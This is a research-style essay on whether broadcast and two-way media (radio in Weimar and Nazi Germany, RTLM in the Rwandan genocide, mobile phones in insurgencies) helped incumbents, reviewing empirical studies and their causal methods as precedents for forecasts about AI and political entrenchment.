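# Whether radio, mobile phones and social media entrenched incumbents, and what that implies for forecasts about AI

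## What the question asks and how the studies measure an answer

Radio reached mass audiences in the 1920s and 1930s, mobile phones spread across most of the world in the 1990s and 2000s, and social media followed soon after. Each changed how governments speak to citizens and how citizens speak to one another. Scholars have argued ever since about whether these changes helped the people in power more than the people trying to remove them. Forecasters who ask whether artificial intelligence (AI) will make rulers harder to remove often look to these technologies for precedents.

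Andrew Little's *Communication Technology and Protest* (2016) lists several studies in which better communication or new political information raised opposition to those in power, and others in which it lowered opposition. Some of this disagreement is real, but some arises because the studies measure different things and describe them in similar words.

### Terms

An *incumbent* is the government, party or faction that holds state power when a technology arrives or comes into use. A *challenger* is anyone who seeks to replace or resist the incumbent, such as an opposition party, a crowd of protesters or a rebel army. The same organisation can be both at different times. The Nazi Party, for example, was a challenger until January 1933 and the incumbent from then on.

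*Entrenchment* means a fall in the chance that an incumbent loses power. An incumbent can become more entrenched while becoming less popular. For example, after the internet arrives, a president's approval might drop from 60% to 40% while the yearly chance of an overthrow drops from 10% to 5%, because the police have learned to trace protest organisers through their phones.

A *weak state* cannot reliably enforce its rules, collect taxes or keep order across its territory. In Afghanistan before 2021, for example, officials in Kabul ran courts and collected customs duties while Taliban judges and tax collectors did the same work in much of the countryside. In *Explosive connections?*, a study of media and violence in Africa, Warren (2015) takes up an older idea that a state's power fades with distance, and adds that roads, electricity and mass communication have repeatedly let states reach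 further. A radio signal can reach a valley that no policeman visits, so a new medium may matter more in a weak state than in a well-policed one, though it is not obvious whom it would favour.

A *reference class* is a group of comparable past cases, and a *base rate* is how often an outcome occurred in that group. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman gave an example in McKinsey Quarterly. While writing a textbook with a team, he asked a colleague how similar teams had fared. The colleague estimated that about 40% had failed and that the others had taken seven to ten years to finish. Similar textbook teams are the reference class, and about 40% is the base rate of failure.

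The choice of reference class can change the answer a lot. *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) covers 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010. Military regimes ended at a rate of about 13% a year and monarchies at about 2%. If a king rose through the army and rules with a council of officers, a forecaster must choose which rate to start from. Any count of how often a technology helped incumbents has the same problem.

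### Four outcomes

A technology can change opinions and votes, how many people take part in protest or violence, whether a government survives, and whether a type of regime, such as autocracy, survives. People often treat evidence about one of these as evidence about the others.

The fall of a leader, the fall of a regime and a transition to democracy are different events, as three cases from Geddes and her co-authors show. After Islamists assassinated the Egyptian president Anwar Sadat, Hosni Mubarak, a member of the same inner circle, took over and the regime survived. When protests drove out the Shah of Iran in 1979, clerics seized the state and autocracy continued under a new ruling group. In Tunisia in 2011, the dictator fled and elites who had once backed him helped to move the country toward democracy. Only about 45% of leadership changes in autocracies since the Second World War also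 brought down the regime, and fewer than a quarter led to democracy. Geddes and her co-authors calculate that treating every fall of a leader as the fall of a regime underestimates the stability of autocracies by about half, while counting only democratisations overestimates their survival by 100%.

Most research on media concerns opinions, votes, protest and violence, partly because each region has its own vote share and protest count, while a country has only one government. FREE Policy Briefs' *Political Implications of the Rise of Mobile Broadband Internet* describes a study by Sergei Guriev, Nikita Melnikov and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya that used surveys from 2,232 regions in 116 countries over ten years. Too few governments have fallen to provide a sample that large.

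Forecasts about entrenchment concern whether incumbents stay in power, and it is uncertain how changes in support or protest affect that. Where elections decide who rules, a government that loses support can lose its majority, but an autocrat may respond with arrests. A failed protest wave can leave rulers safer than before, because the police now know who marched.

Some studies do examine regime type. Espen Rød and Nils Weidmann found no statistical relationship between internet penetration and changes in democratisation scores across authoritarian countries from 1993 to 2010. According to *Autocracy and Resistance in the Internet Age*, much of this research used data from before Facebook and Twitter spread. An average effect of zero could also mean that the internet helped some autocrats and hurt others.

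### Persuasion, coordination and surveillance

A medium can affect politics by three main routes, and each of them is open to incumbents and challengers alike.

Persuasion changes what people believe or want. A government can praise itself over the air, and a rebel or foreign station can attack it. These broadcasts can have effects the sender didn't want. Warren, for example, cites evidence that foreign broadcasts had a stabilising effect in communist East Germany. Little argues more generally that better information about a government's popularity must sometimes show that it is more popular than people had supposed. Citizens also adjust for how easy it has become to complain, so it takes more criticism than before to convince them that a government is unusually disliked.

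Little expects a more definite effect from coordination, which helps people who already share a view act together. In his model, a citizen's reward for protesting is the government's unpopularity, θ. Her cost grows with the gap between her own tactics (when, where and how she protests) and everyone else's. If she follows her best guess about the others, her expected cost is k/β, where k is how costly protest is in general and β is the precision of her guess. She protests if her estimate of θ is at least k/β. If k is 6 and a message giving the place and time of a protest raises β from 2 to 3, the unpopularity needed to bring her out drops from 3 to 2, even though her opinion of the government has not changed.

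The simple version of the model leaves out the police, who can read the same message. It also assumes that technology makes citizens better informed, and Little notes that the effects reverse when it confuses them. Incumbents also need to coordinate their supporters. During the attempted coup in Turkey in July 2016, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan called supporters into the streets over a video call that a television presenter held up to the studio camera.

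Surveillance and informing give one side knowledge about the other. Security services can intercept calls, and civilians can report rebels without being seen entering a police station. In *Is the Phone Mightier Than the Sword?*, Shapiro and Weidmann (2015) mention both possibilities and find that mobile coverage reduced insurgent violence in Iraq. Challengers can also use phones to disrupt informing. Insurgents swamped a tip hotline run by British forces around Basra, making roughly 1,200 false calls for every five genuine ones on the worst days, according to *Information and Communication Technologies, Wartime Informing, and Insurgent Violence*. The genuine tips nonetheless appear to have reduced some kinds of attack.

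Insurgents have disagreed about whether phones help them. In *Coordination and security*, Shapiro and Siegel (2015) observe that attacks on mobile networks were central to insurgent campaigns in Afghanistan and India, whereas insurgents in Iraq threatened companies that failed to keep the network running. They attribute the difference to two opposing effects of phones, which help insurgents coordinate but also help people inform on them. In a summary for Good Authority, *Will cell phones help insurgents or the regimes they oppose?*, they add that it is often unclear beforehand which effect will be larger.

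### Broadcast and two-way media

A *broadcast medium*, such as radio, lets a few senders reach many people who cannot reply through it. A *two-way medium*, such as the mobile phone or social media, also lets users send messages to one another. This difference affects all three routes. Whoever controls the transmitter, usually the government, has most of radio's persuasive power. Phones, unlike radio sets, also produce data that can be used to monitor their owners.

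Warren builds a theory on this contrast. A station that wants the largest possible audience has reason to make broad appeals, often to national unity, and listeners know that others are hearing the same message. Phone calls are mostly private and between people of the same group, which suits divisive messages. Using household surveys from 24 African states, Warren found less collective violence where more people had radios, and more of it where more people had mobile phones. The link with phones was strongest where radio had never become widespread.

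The theory describes a tendency, and there are exceptions. In Rwanda in 1994, extremists used radio to urge on a genocide. Social media also fits the theory's division poorly, because an account with ten million followers works much like a radio station. Counts of violent events are better evidence about order than about power, because governments can survive a great deal of violence and commit some of it themselves.

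### How researchers isolate cause

Phone companies build first in populous, wealthy places, and protests are more common in cities than in villages regardless of phone coverage. If researchers simply compared places with and without coverage, they would attribute the effects of cities to phones. They commonly avoid this problem in three ways.

One method relies on hills, which can block a signal from one village but not the next for reasons unrelated to politics. Studies of radio in Rwanda use it. *Cell Phone Access and Insurgent Violence* applies a strict version in Afghanistan. It models signal strength across the country and compares small squares of land where the signal is just strong enough for a phone with squares where it is just too weak. Minor features of the terrain determine which of these squares have service. Hills also affect roads, farming and ambushes, so the method is most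 convincing when it compares close neighbours, and the Afghan result strictly applies only to places near the edge of coverage.

Another design follows the same places over time. Difference-in-differences takes the change in an outcome, such as protest, in places that gained coverage and subtracts the change in places that did not. Christensen and Garfias (2018), in *Can You Hear Me Now?*, used it on worldwide data about mobile coverage and protest from 2007 to 2014. Differences between places that stay constant, such as an old tradition of dissent, cancel out. The method assumes that the outcome would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the technology. This assumption fails if companies build towers in towns where unrest is already growing.

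The last is the *instrumental variable*, an outside factor that shifts access to a technology and affects the outcome only through that access. Economists studying protest in Africa used lightning, which damages equipment and slows the spread of networks. Suppose districts with frequent lightning have 20 percentage points less coverage than other districts and two fewer protests a year. Dividing two by 0.2 gives an estimate of ten more protests a year when a district goes from no coverage to full coverage. The estimate is wrong if lightning also harms crops and poor harvests cause protests, and no statistical test can fully rule that out.

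### Relative and national effects

All of these designs measure a *relative effect*, the difference between places with and without the technology. This may differ from the effect on the whole country because of *spillover*, the effects on places or people that the medium did not reach directly.

Suppose a country has ten districts with 20 protests a year in each, and phones reach five of the districts. In one scenario, activists from the other five travel to the connected districts, where it is easier to gather a crowd, and some of them no longer march at home. In another, news of the protests spreads by word of mouth and prompts more protests in the unconnected districts too.

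| | Before phones | After: activists travel | After: news spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protests in each covered district | 20 | 24 | 30 |
| Protests in each uncovered district | 20 | 14 | 26 |
| Relative effect of coverage | – | +10 | +4 |
| Protests in the whole country | 200 | 190 | 280 |

A careful study can find a larger effect of phone coverage in a country where protests fell than in one where they rose. In a country where activists travel between districts, the study finds that coverage adds ten protests per district. Multiplying by five districts suggests that phones added 50 protests, but the country actually had ten fewer. In a country where news spreads between districts, the same study finds that coverage adds four protests per district. That suggests an increase of 20, but the true increase is 80.

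Economists call this the missing intercept problem, and Moll's *From Cross-section to Aggregates* sets it out with an equation. Let a district's outcome be y = α + βx + γX, where x is the district's own coverage and X is the country's average coverage. Comparing districts recovers only β, because X is the same for all of them and cancels. The effect of covering the whole country is β + γ. When activists travel, β is 10 and γ is −12, so extending phones to all ten districts would leave each with 18 protests, while the comparison alone would predict 30.

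A smaller trial does not solve this problem. Truth on the Market's *The Invisible Hand Screws Up Your Regression* (2025) gives the example of a treatment that raises firms' output. The treated firms' revenue rises relative to their competitors', but total revenue can still fall because the price drops. The gap between the trial's estimate and the effect of treating the whole market grows as the treated share shrinks, because more of the market remains to be treated.

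In politics γ may well be large. A ruler who fears mobile phones might hire more police, jail editors or buy interception equipment, and these responses affect every district, whether or not it has coverage. A comparison between districts therefore leaves them out, although they are among the most likely to decide whether a government survives.

Estimating national effects from regional comparisons takes further assumptions or much better data. *Estimating the Missing Intercept* (Matthes, Nagasaka and Schwartzman, 2025) combines regional comparisons with changes in national totals over time. The method revealed relatively little about the national effect of government spending when applied to yearly data for American states. It was more informative with quarterly county data, and found large effects of stock-market wealth on national employment. Few countries with weak governments have records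 of protest, opinion or violence nearly as good as either dataset.

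## Radio in Germany before and after Hitler took office

Germany offers a clear test of whether a broadcast medium helps whoever controls it, because the same transmitters carried programmes against the Nazi Party until January 1933 and for it afterwards. Germans voted in five parliamentary elections between 1928 and 1933, so researchers can see how the change in programmes affected voting in the same districts.

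### The transmitters change sides

The German post office and private investors founded nine regional broadcasting companies in 1923 and 1924. The stations carried concerts, plays, lectures, sport and weather reports. A 1926 regulation forbade political content, and the stations broadcast nothing about the 1928 election campaign.

In 1929 the Nazis and other right-wing parties organised a referendum against the reparations that Germany owed after the First World War. The government campaigned against the proposal on the radio and then kept broadcasting news, lectures and speeches that favoured the republic. In 1930 it gave airtime to every major party except the Nazis and the Communists. In the presidential election of spring 1932, the incumbent, Paul von Hindenburg, was the only candidate who could use the radio. His main opponent was Adolf Hitler. The Nazis got on the air three times before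 the parliamentary election of July 1932, when Chancellor Franz von Papen wanted closer ties with them. He had given up on that by the November campaign, when they got no airtime.

In the second half of 1932, the government put the regional companies under the Interior Ministry and ordered every station to carry a daily "Government Hour". Hitler therefore took over a centralised national network when Hindenburg appointed him chancellor on 30 January 1933. He spoke on the radio 16 times in the five weeks before the March election. The Nazis kept every other party off the air except their coalition partner, the nationalist DNVP.

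| Election | Political content on the radio | Nazi radio appearances in the campaign | Nazi vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1928 | None | 0 | 2.6% |
| September 1930 | For the government | 0 | 18.2% |
| July 1932 | For the government | 3 | 37.3% |
| November 1932 | For the government | 0 | 33.1% |
| March 1933 | For the Nazis | 28 | 43.9% |

### Separating radio from everything else

The table cannot show radio's effect, because much else changed between these elections, including the economy during the Depression. Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, compared districts with good reception to districts with little. They entered the location, frequency and power of every transmitter into an engineering model to predict the signal in each of about 950 districts at each election.

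Much of Germany is flat, so hills alone did not create enough variation in radio reception. Adena and colleagues also had to use distance from the transmitters, which broadcasters had put in or beside big cities. This makes their design weaker than one that relies only on terrain. To compensate, they compared districts within the same region and controlled for population, distance to the nearest large city, occupations, religion and 1924 voting.

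A strong signal does not mean that people listened. The best evidence on listening is the number of households that paid the monthly radio fee, but district figures exist only for April 1931, 1932 and 1933. Adena and colleagues found that a stronger signal added subscribers only between two thresholds, because reception was too poor below the lower one and already clear above the upper one. They used this relationship to predict the subscription rate in every district at every election.

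Their main equation, leaving out the controls, is:

Nazi vote = district effect + election effect + β × slant × exposure

Exposure is the signal or the predicted subscription rate. Slant is 0 in 1928, −1 from 1929 to 1932 and +1 in 1933. The district and election effects make this a form of difference-in-differences. β was positive, which means that radio reduced the Nazi vote while the party's opponents controlled broadcasting and increased it once the Nazis did. Where the predicted subscription rate was 8.2 percentage points higher, the Nazi vote was about one point lower under the republic's broadcasts and about one point higher under Nazi ones. The coding is crude, since it treats Papen's radio in July 1932 as no more favorable to the Nazis than the radio of 1930.

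Adena and colleagues then ran placebo tests, which look for an effect where none should exist. They checked whether radio signals from 1928 to 1933 were correlated with the results of elections held between 1920 and 1928, before radio turned political. Of 120 tests, 10 were significant at the 10% level, and chance alone would produce about 12. Radio also had no significant link with the Nazi vote in 1928.

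To separate the effect of who controlled radio from that of new transmitters, the researchers also held each district's signal at its level in a single year, such as 1928. Radio's estimated effect on the Nazi vote was still negative in 1930 and positive in 1933, so new transmitters cannot explain the reversal. Violence and the arrest of opponents could still explain part of the 1933 result if they were worse in places with good reception. However, the district characteristics associated with good reception predicted, if anything, smaller Nazi gains that year.

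### How many votes

Adena and colleagues estimate that without radio the Nazis would have won 22.3% of the vote in September 1930 instead of 18.2%. Each extra point on the predicted subscription rate reduced the Nazi gain since 1928 by 0.217 points. The average rate was 18.76%, which gives a reduction of about 4.1 points (0.217 × 18.76). Without radio, the Nazis would have come close to the Social Democrats, the largest party, who won 24.5%. Adena and colleagues suggest that this might have given the Nazis more say over the choice of chancellor as early as 1930.

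The same method for March 1933 gives 0.128 × 22.83, or about 2.9 points, which is about a quarter of the Nazis' gain since November. With radio switched off from January, they would have won 41.0% of the vote instead of 43.9%.

Both figures extend a relative effect to the whole country, so they leave out any spillover through newspapers or relatives. In 1933, districts with radio lost the anti-Nazi broadcasts just as they gained pro-Nazi ones. The 2.9-point gain therefore measures the combined effect of both changes, and part of it may have come from the end of the hostile programmes. The gain is also smaller than the 4.1 points the party had lost because of radio in 1930.

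The 1930 broadcasts were also more persuasive than those of 1933. Assuming four voters listened to each subscribed set, Adena and colleagues calculate that the 1930 broadcasts persuaded 36.8% of their audience not to vote for extremists, while the 1933 broadcasts persuaded only 9.8% of theirs to vote for the Nazis. The 1933 campaign was shorter and aimed mainly at poor workers, who seldom owned radios. It is also harder to persuade people to vote for a party than to persuade them not to, since they can avoid voting for it by staying at home.

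Even so, 2.9 points could have decided whether Hitler's coalition won a majority in 1933. The DNVP won about 8%, which gave the coalition a narrow majority. Without the radio gain, the two parties would have had about 49%, if none of the lost votes had gone to the DNVP. Losing the majority probably would not have removed Hitler. He already commanded the police, and his government had arrested the Communist leaders and suspended most civil liberties before the vote. The Enabling Act, which let his cabinet make laws without parliament, needed a two-thirds majority, which he got with the help of the Catholic Centre Party.

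### Members, denunciations and backlash

Elections after March 1933 are poor evidence of what Germans wanted, so Adena and colleagues studied party membership instead. In a sample of membership cards from 613 districts, radio had no significant link with new Nazi memberships in 1932. Between February and May 1933, more people joined where the signal was stronger. Adena and colleagues attribute 58% of the new members in the first two months of Nazi control to radio, a much larger share than for votes. Some of these people may have joined without changing their political views, because membership could bring a job or protection and they heard daily on the radio that the Nazis were in power.

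For the later 1930s, they compared cities by signal strength in 1937. One outcome was the number of antisemitic letters that residents sent to *Der Stürmer*, a Nazi newspaper. The other was the number of Jews deported to concentration camps before 1942, used as a rough measure of denunciations because most Gestapo cases against Jews began with reports from non-Jewish locals. Deportations also reflect the hostility of local officials. Cities with a signal one standard deviation stronger (a typical difference between cities) had 21% more deportations and 22% more letters. The average city had 11.7 deportations and 1.76 letters, so the increase in letters amounts to about one extra letter for every three cities.

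Radio had no significant effect on attacks on synagogues during the pogrom of November 1938, probably because the party organised most of them. All these results come from comparing cities at a single time, so they are less secure than the results on votes, which come from following districts across elections.

In some places propaganda caused a backlash, moving people away from its message, which the averages do not show. Adena and colleagues used massacres of Jews during the Black Death of 1348 to 1350 as a measure of historical local antisemitism. In cities with such a massacre, radio's effect on letters and deportations was 2.6 to 3.8 times the average. In cities that had a Jewish community at the time but no massacre, a one-standard-deviation stronger signal was associated with 28% fewer deportations and 45% fewer letters.

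They explain the backlash by arguing that listeners who knew the claims about Jews were false came to think worse of the regime, and that some may have become readier to hide their neighbours. They add that the backlash helps to separate persuasion from coordination, because broadcasts that only signalled that the authorities would welcome denunciations should not have reduced denunciations anywhere. This seems right, although a city's conduct in 1349 may be correlated with other lasting differences, such as trade or wealth, and nobody recorded what the listeners thought.

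The backlash reduced cooperation with persecution in some cities, but these data contain no evidence that it endangered the regime, which fell to foreign armies in 1945. Radio's effect on the regime's survival is unknown because the data measure only support and participation.

### How much propaganda added

Voting results show that radio reduced the Nazi vote until Hitler became chancellor. Yet in August 1933 the propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, said that the Nazis could not have taken power without radio. The historian Clemens Zimmermann argues that such boasts misled later scholars into thinking that the propaganda worked.

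Other evidence supports the view that media had limited influence. Publishers such as Ullstein and Mosse attacked Hitler in newspapers with millions of readers, but many of those readers apparently voted for him. In *To Constantly Swim against the Tide Is Suicide*, the historian Jochen Hung treats the Nazi rise as a prime example of how little the mass media can dictate. But he does not compare readers with similar people who did not read these papers, so the hostile press may still have slowed the Nazis, as hostile radio did. Newspapers also risked losing customers, a pressure the government did not face over its radio programmes. Some long-time readers of Ullstein's *Vossische Zeitung* cancelled their subscriptions in 1929 because they disliked its partisan tone, and in December 1931 the company told its senior editors to tone down political coverage.

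The Nazis' own campaigning seems to have done less than contemporaries believed. Selb and Munzert (2018), in *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects*, studied Hitler's 455 public appearances between March 1927 and March 1933, which drew at least 4.5 million people. They matched places he visited with similar places he did not, left out neighbouring areas in case the effect had spread, and compared the change in the vote. The speeches had a negligible effect except in the presidential runoff of April 1932, which followed a very short and one-sided campaign. This finding does not conflict with the radio results, which Selb and Munzert did not re-estimate. Because they compared places Hitler visited with places he did not, their estimates also leave out any effect that newspaper reports of the speeches had across Germany.

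King, Rosen and colleagues (2008), in *Ordinary Economic Voting Behavior in the Extraordinary Election of Adolf Hitler*, explain the Nazi vote by the Depression, which hurt groups with different interests and led some to vote for the Nazis and others to turn elsewhere. The effect of radio is small enough to be consistent with this explanation. The Nazi share rose by more than 15 points between 1928 and 1930, while radio was reducing the party's support.

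Radio therefore slowed the Nazis but did not save the republic. In the November 1932 election the party's vote share fell from 37.3% to 33.1%, yet Hitler became chancellor less than three months later. He got the post through negotiations between Hindenburg and Papen, who hoped to constrain the Nazis by bringing them into government. Keeping a party off the air can reduce its vote, but it does little to stop a president from appointing the party's leader.

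Adena and colleagues conclude that restrictions on extremist speech help to protect a young democracy. But Germany also shows the risk of relying on them, because the republic's governments had built a system for deciding who could speak on the radio, and Hitler used it against them within days of taking office. Whether the restrictions were worth having depends on how likely the extremists were to gain office despite them, and in Germany that turned out to be very likely.

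### A fragile democracy with a strong bureaucracy

Germany in 1932 resembled a weak state in some ways. No coalition could command a stable majority, governments relied on presidential decrees, and the Nazis routinely used violence in their campaigns. Yet officials could enforce rules across the country. They collected the radio fee of two marks a month and punished evaders severely. After Hitler's release from prison, Bavaria banned him from public speaking in March 1925, and Prussia, Saxony and several other states followed. Bavaria's ban lasted two years, and police at the time reported falling attendance at Nazi meetings.

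The Nazis inherited this capacity and added to it. They prosecuted people for listening to foreign stations, and party wardens helped set up communal radios and reported illegal listening. But the historian Ulrike Weckel points out that radio owners still chose whether to tune in to Hitler's speeches.

A government in a weak state may control the main transmitter but be unable to keep rebel or foreign stations off the air, so the German results probably overstate what control of a single national station would achieve there. Radio's effects on persecution in Germany also depended on the state, because denunciations led to arrests only if the police acted on them. RTLM, the station that urged on the Rwandan genocide, instead called on its listeners to do the killing themselves.

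## Hate radio in the Rwandan genocide

Rwanda's Hutu majority had dominated its politics since independence from Belgium in 1962. Before then, the ruling elite had come from the Tutsi minority, about a tenth of the population. Hundreds of thousands of Tutsi fled abroad during later outbreaks of violence. In October 1990 an army of these refugees and their children, the Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), invaded from Uganda. President Juvénal Habyarimana, a Hutu, signed a peace agreement with the RPF at Arusha in Tanzania in August 1993. On 6 April 1994 attackers shot down his plane. Within days, extremists in the Hutu parties took over the government. By late July soldiers, militias and ordinary citizens had killed at least 500,000 Tutsi, along with many Hutu who opposed the new rulers.

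### How RTLM became the government's station

Hutu hard-liners founded Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM) after they lost control of the state broadcaster, Radio Rwanda. Until 1992 Radio Rwanda ran extracts from President Habyarimana's speeches before the daily news. In March of that year it falsely warned that Tutsi were about to murder Hutu leaders in the Bugesera region, in order to provoke massacres of Tutsi there. Opposition parties joined a coalition government the next month and insisted that the station change direction. Ferdinand Nahimana, who supervised it, lost his post, and a new director, Jean-Marie Vianney Higiro, moved it toward nonpartisan coverage.

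Nahimana later helped found RTLM. Human Rights Watch's *Propaganda and Practice* traces 40 of its 50 founders to three northern prefectures (provinces), mostly the two that formed Habyarimana's political base. The founders included two government ministers and a vice-president of the Interahamwe, the ruling party's militia. Habyarimana was the largest shareholder, according to the International Criminal Tribunal for Rwanda (ICTR), the United Nations court that tried the station's founders, in *Prosecutor v. Nahimana et al* (2003). RTLM was private in name, but it used equipment from government ministries and hired staff from Radio Rwanda. In the mornings it broadcast on Radio Rwanda's frequencies while the state station was off the air.

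RTLM started on 8 July 1993 according to Article 19's *Broadcasting Genocide*, or in August according to Human Rights Watch, and soon became the most popular station in the country. It played lively music, took calls from listeners and passed on unchecked gossip. Higiro compared it to a conversation among friends over banana beer. Radio Rwanda was more formal, and many listeners suspected it of hiding bad news about the war. Li's *Echoes of violence* (2004) draws on interviews with Rwandans in 2000, including one with a woman who remembered that on the morning after the president's death Radio Rwanda played classical music while RTLM gave the news.

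Before April 1994, RTLM served the president's party but attacked his own government's policy, denouncing the Arusha agreement on air. The information minister, Faustin Rucogoza, complained in writing in October 1993, then summoned Nahimana and a fellow founder, Jean-Bosco Barayagwiza, to two meetings. They admitted mistakes, but the station later mocked the minister on air for being unable to stop it. Rucogoza was preparing a case against RTLM for the cabinet when he and his family were murdered on 7 April.

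Once the hard-liners took control of the government, RTLM spoke for it. The new prime minister went on air, and announcers called for the extermination of the Tutsi, named people to kill, and made clear that the authorities would not punish killers. Higiro, whom RTLM had also marked for death, fled the country. His replacement was a journalist whom Radio Rwanda had fired in 1992 for his part in the Bugesera incitement.

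The ICTR sentenced Nahimana to life in prison and Barayagwiza to 35 years (*Three Media Leaders convicted for Genocide*). Its appeals chamber later quashed most of the guilty verdicts (*UN Appeals Court Rules Out Genocide Conspiracy in 'Media Case'*, 2007). The trial judges had found that some people died because RTLM broadcast their names. A trial could not determine how much of the killing across the country depended on the station.

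### Hills, signals and prosecutions

In *Propaganda and Conflict* (2014), Yanagizawa-Drott estimated how many people took part in the genocide because of RTLM. The station had a 1,000-watt transmitter on Mount Muhe in the northwest and a 100-watt one in the capital, Kigali. He obtained the transmitters' specifications from the government and used engineering software to predict, for each 90-metre square of land, whether an ordinary radio could pick up the signal. He measured coverage as the share of a village's area with reception, which averaged only 18.5% across villages.

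Villages near the transmitters differed from other villages in ways that could have affected the violence. The northwest was the hard-liners' political base, but fewer Tutsi lived in the north, and the RPF advanced from there. Yanagizawa-Drott therefore controlled for distance to the transmitter and for each village's altitude and ruggedness, and compared only villages in the same commune, a unit of about ten villages. The remaining differences in coverage come mainly from whether a hill stands between the village and the transmitter. They were not significantly related to population, distance to roads and towns, or the other village characteristics he checked.

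No reliable village-level death records cover the whole country, so he instead used prosecutions in the *gacaca* courts, which Rwanda set up in 2001 to try genocide suspects in their communities. About 77,000 people faced charges as organisers, leaders or members of armed groups, which he calls militia violence. Another 432,000 faced charges for killings and assaults outside such groups, which he calls individual violence. His sample covers 1,065 of the country's 1,513 villages, mostly because the names of the others did not match across datasets.

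The main equation, leaving out the controls, is:

log(people prosecuted) = commune effect + β × coverage

With the controls for distance and terrain, β is 0.526 for all violence, so a village with full coverage would have e^0.526, or about 1.69, times as many participants as the same village with none. Few villages had anything near full coverage, so an increase of one standard deviation, 0.225, is a more realistic comparison. Multiplying 0.526 by 0.225 gives 0.118, or about 12.6% more participants. Across his specifications, the increase is 12 to 13% for all violence, 13 to 14% for militia violence and 10 to 11% for individual violence.

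These figures could reflect persuasion, coordination or both. RTLM dehumanised Tutsi, and it also told Hutu that they could loot Tutsi property with impunity and that people who refused to join in would count as accomplices of the enemy. Militia violence hardly changed at low levels of coverage and rose sharply once most of a village could hear the station. This fits coordination, since joining an attack is safer when many neighbours have heard the same call, but the estimates for each level of coverage are imprecise. The effect was about half as strong in communes where the share of Hutu household heads with some primary schooling was six percentage points higher. Yanagizawa-Drott suggests this is because people who could read had access to less extreme newspapers.

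### From villages to the whole country

Militia violence in a village was also higher where more people in other villages within 10 kilometres could receive RTLM. Coverage between 10 and 20 kilometres away made no detectable difference to militia violence, and coverage in other villages had no significant effect on individual violence at any distance.

Part of this spillover may come from killers who travelled, and part from new recruits. One killer recalled that Interahamwe reinforcements arrived by vehicle from the surrounding area to lead the bigger operations. The courts tried people where they had committed the crime, so a militiaman who heard RTLM at home and killed in the next village would add to that village's count.

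Yanagizawa-Drott then used both effects to calculate how many people would have faced prosecution if RTLM had reached nobody.

| | Actual prosecutions | Estimated without RTLM | Attributed to RTLM | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Militia violence, direct effect only | 77,269 | 71,311 | 5,958 | 7.7% |
| Militia violence, with spillovers | 77,269 | 54,841 | 22,428 | 29.0% |
| Individual violence | 432,557 | 404,240 | 28,317 | 6.5% |
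| All violence | 509,826 | 459,111 | 50,715 | 9.9% |

He attributes about 51,000 perpetrators to the station, a tenth of the total. Among militia perpetrators, he attributes roughly 16,000 to spillovers from neighbouring villages and about 6,000 to direct exposure, so a study that ignored spillovers would have missed most of RTLM's effect on the militias.

The total is very uncertain. He repeated the calculation 500 times, drawing coefficients at random from the plausible range, and the results had a standard deviation of about 21,000. Anything from under 10,000 to over 90,000 perpetrators is consistent with his data. If deaths were proportional to prosecutions, RTLM caused about 50,000 deaths, but he calls that assumption speculative.

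Roméo Dallaire, the commander of the UN peacekeepers, urged other countries to jam RTLM. American officials decided against it, and the Defense Department put the cost at about $4 million. Jamming might have prevented less violence than the estimate implies, because the new government also controlled Radio Rwanda and could have moved RTLM's announcers there. It might also have prevented more, because the estimate comes from comparing villages and so leaves out any help RTLM gave the hard-liners in their national struggle with moderate Hutu.

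### Two checks on the prosecution data

Prosecutions are an imperfect measure because courts may have missed more killers in some villages than in others. If RTLM led to more deaths, for example, fewer witnesses survived to testify, and the estimate of its effect would be too low. Yanagizawa-Drott's first check instead uses a household survey from 1999 and 2000 that asked women how many of their children had died. Deaths were higher where RTLM reception was better, but only among families who had lived in the same village during the genocide, and mainly among sons. Killers in 1994 targeted males in particular, so ordinary illness does not easily explain this pattern.

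The other check uses Radio Rwanda as a placebo. It was the only station in the country in the years after the genocide, so good reception might have encouraged witnesses to come forward. Places with good radio reception might also have been more violent for other reasons. Radio Rwanda's coverage had no significant link with prosecutions, and RTLM's estimated effect stayed about the same with both stations in the analysis.

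The placebo test with Radio Rwanda makes it unlikely that good reception in itself explains the prosecutions, but it gives only modest support to the claim that RTLM's particular message was responsible. Richards, Baele and Coan (2019) point out in *Studying "Radio Machete"* that the two stations aired similarly extremist material once the genocide began, and Human Rights Watch describes them as collaborating to deliver a single message. Radio Rwanda may have had less effect because internal power struggles paralysed it in the opening weeks, when much of the killing took place, or because listeners trusted it less. The estimate for Radio Rwanda is also imprecise. With both stations in the equation, its coefficient is −0.004, with a 95% range of roughly −0.54 to 0.54, while RTLM's is 0.56.

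### What perpetrators said about the radio

The political scientist Scott Straus had already challenged the popular image of RTLM as a "radio machete" in *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2007). In a shorter version of the article, *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, he tests and rejects the claims that RTLM set off the violence across the country and that it turned most ordinary participants into killers.

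Straus first questioned how much of the country RTLM reached. The genocide was nationwide, but the available evidence suggested that the station's signal was not. He had no precise data on its range and relied partly on the testimony of a radio technician at the ICTR. Yanagizawa-Drott's later maps support this, showing that the average village had reception over less than a fifth of its area. The gaps in coverage also made Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate possible, because his method needs villages that could not hear the station. They help explain why he attributes only a tenth of the violence to RTLM.

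Straus argues from the timing of the violence, which began immediately in some areas and two weeks or more later in others. He compared when it began in about two-thirds of communes with four guesses at RTLM's range, and none fitted well. The mountainous northwest, where he expected poor reception, was among the first areas to see killing. This objection does not undermine Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate, which measures how many people took part by the end, whenever the killing started.

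The other part concerns content, because most of the killing took place between 6 April and early May, while the most inflammatory broadcasts in Straus's sample date from mid-May onwards. This would be a serious problem for the estimate if the sample were good, but Straus had only 34 translated transcripts, with four from the first month and eleven undated. Richards and colleagues have since listed 251 RTLM files in Kinyarwanda, Rwanda's main language, and could find no translation for 147 of them. The early broadcasts may have been milder than the later ones, but four transcripts are too few to tell. Broadcasts may also have had an effect without calling for extermination, by announcing that the new authorities approved of attacks.

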